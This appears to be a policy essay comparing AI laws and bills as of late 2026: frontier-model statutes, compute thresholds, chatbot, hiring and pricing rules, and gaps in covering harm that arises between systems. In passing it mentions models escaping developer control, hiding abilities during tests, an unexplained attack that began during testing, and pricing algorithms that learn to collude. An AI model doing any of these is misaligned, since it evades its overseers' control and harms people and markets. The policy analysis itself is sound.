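Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended laws such as SB 53 and RAISE as the right way to start addressing loss of control. He argues that disclosure would give lawmakers the evidence to write binding rules later, and that rules written too early might become what he calls safety theatre. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* replies that this approach is too slow by his own forecast, which in January 2026 put very powerful AI one or two years away. SB 53 was the easy step, and it passed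 almost three years after ChatGPT appeared.

California may soon go further. In late 2026 Newsom recommended giving the state power to order emergency shutdowns, placing major developers under independent evaluators, and capping the computing power a company can use for AI research done by AI. The cap directly targets Good's intelligence explosion. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

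### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law on frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government testing, and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licences. In December 2026, three bills that would go further were before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

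Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. As introduced in July, it would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and add duties for companies with high revenue and spending, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The biggest companies would have to hire licensed outside organisations to keep assessing their safety. In November, Trahan outlined a revision that would let states keep stronger laws.

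Under the July version, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even one that hospitals depend on. The suspension could last 45 days provisionally or 90 days after a formal finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing and then go to federal court in Washington. The summary includes no arrangements for customers during a suspension.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The bipartisan SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models improve and require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

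Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is that most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. Wiblin cites evidence that AI might do essentially all the work of developing its own successors by the summer of 2027. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of the rules would take effect in July 2028. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, so the government would have some power to act before then.

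Some narrower bills are closer to the single-agent view of risk. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some offenders, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but it probably wouldn't have covered that attack. The bill exempts incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

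### Chatbots, hiring and prices

Legislators have also been regulating uses of AI that have little to do with the size of a model. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human if users could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Users harmed by a violation can sue.

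Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. Illinois goes further and bans employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, regardless of the size of the company that built the AI.

California also amended its competition law to cover pricing algorithms that two or more companies use and that draw on competitors' data. A company may not use or supply such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it may not coerce another company into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. New York bans landlords from setting rents with software that pools data from competing landlords and recommends a price.

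### The provisions side by side

| Law or bill | Trigger | Harm named | Main duty | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk track | Use in a listed field | Harm to health, safety or rights | Manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight | A use |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk track | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Large-scale harm to safety, rights or society | Test, reduce risks, report incidents | A powerful model |
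| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Threats to security, the economy or public health | Report on training and tests | A powerful model |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Safety plan, audits, ability to shut down | A powerful model |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Publish a framework, report incidents | A powerful model |
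| New York RAISE Act | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | The same, with reports in 72 hours | A powerful model |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Catastrophic risk | Publish a framework, yearly audits | A powerful model |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July version) | Over 10²⁶ operations; more duties with revenue and spending | Much as in SB 53 | Framework, audits, emergency orders | A powerful model |
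| MONITOR Act (bill) | Release of an advanced model | Danger from advanced models | Obtain approval first | A powerful model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Internal or external deployment | Serious danger, including from self-improving AI | Meet standards, admit evaluators, accept liability | A powerful model |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot | Suicide, self-harm, deception | Disclosure, crisis procedure, reminders | A use |
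| New York City hiring law | Automated hiring or promotion tool | Discrimination | Yearly bias audit, notice to applicants | A use |
| California pricing law | Pricing algorithm shared by companies | Price fixing | No collusion or coercion through it | Interactions |

Nine of the 13 measures in the table target powerful models, but this overstates their share of AI legislation, because the table includes nearly every well-known frontier measure and only a few of the many laws about uses. Legislators have regulated both kinds of risk, and the California and Illinois legislatures have each done so. Congress has done little about either. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* reports that by August 2026 the only AI measure Congress had passed that session was a law about a use of AI, a ban on sharing sexual deepfakes and "revenge porn".

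Lawmakers sometimes explicitly divide AI regulation between the federal government and the states. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would have overridden state laws on how companies build models but let states regulate how people use them. The FRONTIER Act made a similar division in July. A politician could therefore support federal rules for powerful models and still keep a state's rules on the use of AI in hiring.

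The frontier laws are also sometimes less strict than other AI laws. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and only the attorney general can enforce its penalties, whereas people harmed by a companion chatbot can sue. This is evidence against the idea that legislators reserve their strictest requirements for future catastrophes, though the federal bills would support that idea if they passed.

### How a compute threshold works

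A compute threshold is a legal trigger set by the number of operations used to train a model. Engineers commonly estimate that number as

C ≈ 6ND.

Here N is the number of the model's parameters, or adjustable numbers, used for each piece of text, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American one.

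Performing 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million, not far from the $100 million threshold in SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act. This estimate assumes that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the work takes about 69 million chip-hours, and that each chip-hour costs $2.

Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, and the model can't lower that figure by hiding its abilities during a test. Thresholds are an easy way to decide which models need a closer look, though exceeding one doesn't show that a model is dangerous. They work only if the most capable models are usually the ones that took the most compute to train.

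On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a statement that casts doubt on this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Kaplan as writing, "In many cases they used considerably less." The figures include the later stages of training, so Anthropic isn't leaving out operations that SB 53 would count.

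Most of these models would therefore not be frontier models under SB 53 or the July version of the FRONTIER Act, even though some of them advanced the state of the art. Anthropic may well remain covered. A commenter replying to backslashN notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be above the threshold without contradicting the statement. If they are, the company has to publish a framework and report on those models, but the law requires much less for the smaller Claude models that many customers use.

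Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the training-compute threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOPs. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he thinks it trains models more efficiently than they do. A company's proposal is more believable when it is likely to burden the company itself rather than its competitors.

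But a lower threshold wouldn't help for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ after about 15 months. A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act gives it the power to raise the threshold and mentions no power to lower it. backslashN also worries about treaties, since many proposals depend on inspectors finding every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model.

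Another measure could replace compute, but any single number has weaknesses. OpenAI has suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* (2026) reports Kaplan's counterexample. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of ability, while its o3 model had a worse loss of 0.902 but scored 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan prefers a combination of ability tests, outside auditors stationed at the laboratories, and checks on how much AI is speeding up research.

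Newsom was therefore right that models below the threshold could matter. He had small, specialised models in mind, but these examples come from one of the world's largest AI companies. A developer's spending is probably a better guide than the size of one training run, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating developers on that basis. The FRONTIER Act partly does this through its spending tiers, but they apply only to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

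### Harm that arises between systems

The definitions of catastrophe in the frontier laws exclude most harm from interactions. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, "in a single incident". A frontier model must also have contributed by helping someone make a weapon, committing what would be a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. SB 53 has nearly the same definition. So does a draft bill that Anthropic pitched to Congress, according to a Politico report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

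A market crash like the one in 2010 would not qualify even if frontier models did all the trading, because lawful trades involve neither weapons nor crimes and each program would still be under its owner's control. If petrol stations' software kept prices high, that would not qualify either, because the losses would be spread over millions of purchases and no single incident would reach $1 billion. Gradual disempowerment would not qualify because it does not happen in a single incident.

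European law goes a little further in covering interactions between AI systems. Suppliers of high-risk systems have to document how those systems interact with other AI systems. If a system keeps learning after its release, they also have to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs shape its future inputs, as can happen with predictive policing. Under the code of practice for powerful models, developers should consider whether a model tends to collude, miscoordinate or conflict with other AI systems. These provisions are useful, but each makes one company responsible for examining its own product, and nobody has to examine what all the products do together.

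The pricing laws regulate only some of the relationships between companies that matter. California's law covers competitors who share an algorithm, and it still requires a conspiracy or coercion. It probably wouldn't cover two sellers whose separate programs learn to punish each other's price cuts, the behavior Calvano and colleagues demonstrated.

EU financial rules in force since 2018 go further. Firms must test their trading algorithms, and exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move too sharply. Each exchange is responsible for the market where the algorithms interact, so at least one organisation has to monitor their combined effect. Few AI laws include similar rules, partly because most AI agents don't interact in one place.

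The closest federal proposal is the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced in September 2026. It would have a federal standards institute write guidelines for finding AI agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Like the proposals for agent IDs, it would make agents easier to trace, but it would not limit what well-behaved agents may collectively do to a market.

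### A few developers or many users

The main argument for regulating models is that it is practical, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that at this scale government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones. A regulator with 50 inspectors, for example, could send ten to each laboratory, but if it supervised 6,000 hospitals instead, each inspector would be responsible for 120. When a laboratory fixes a fault in a model, the fix can also reach every hospital that uses it.

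New York City's hiring law shows how hard it can be to supervise users. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published bias audits from only 18. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law lets employers decide whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring to be covered. A city inspector would have to look inside each company to find out.

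This is a good argument for regulating developers first, but not for regulating only them. An inspector at Anthropic or OpenAI can't see whether a hospital still has staff who know how to order supplies by hand, and inspecting a pricing model wouldn't show which competing companies have bought it. Other bodies already supervise hospitals and markets, and they could ask about AI during their existing inspections.

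The defence also depends on there being few developers. Kaplan's figures suggest that a company can build a leading model with less computing than outsiders thought. If the cost of building one keeps falling, many more companies will be able to do it, and supervising the developers would then be more like supervising the users.
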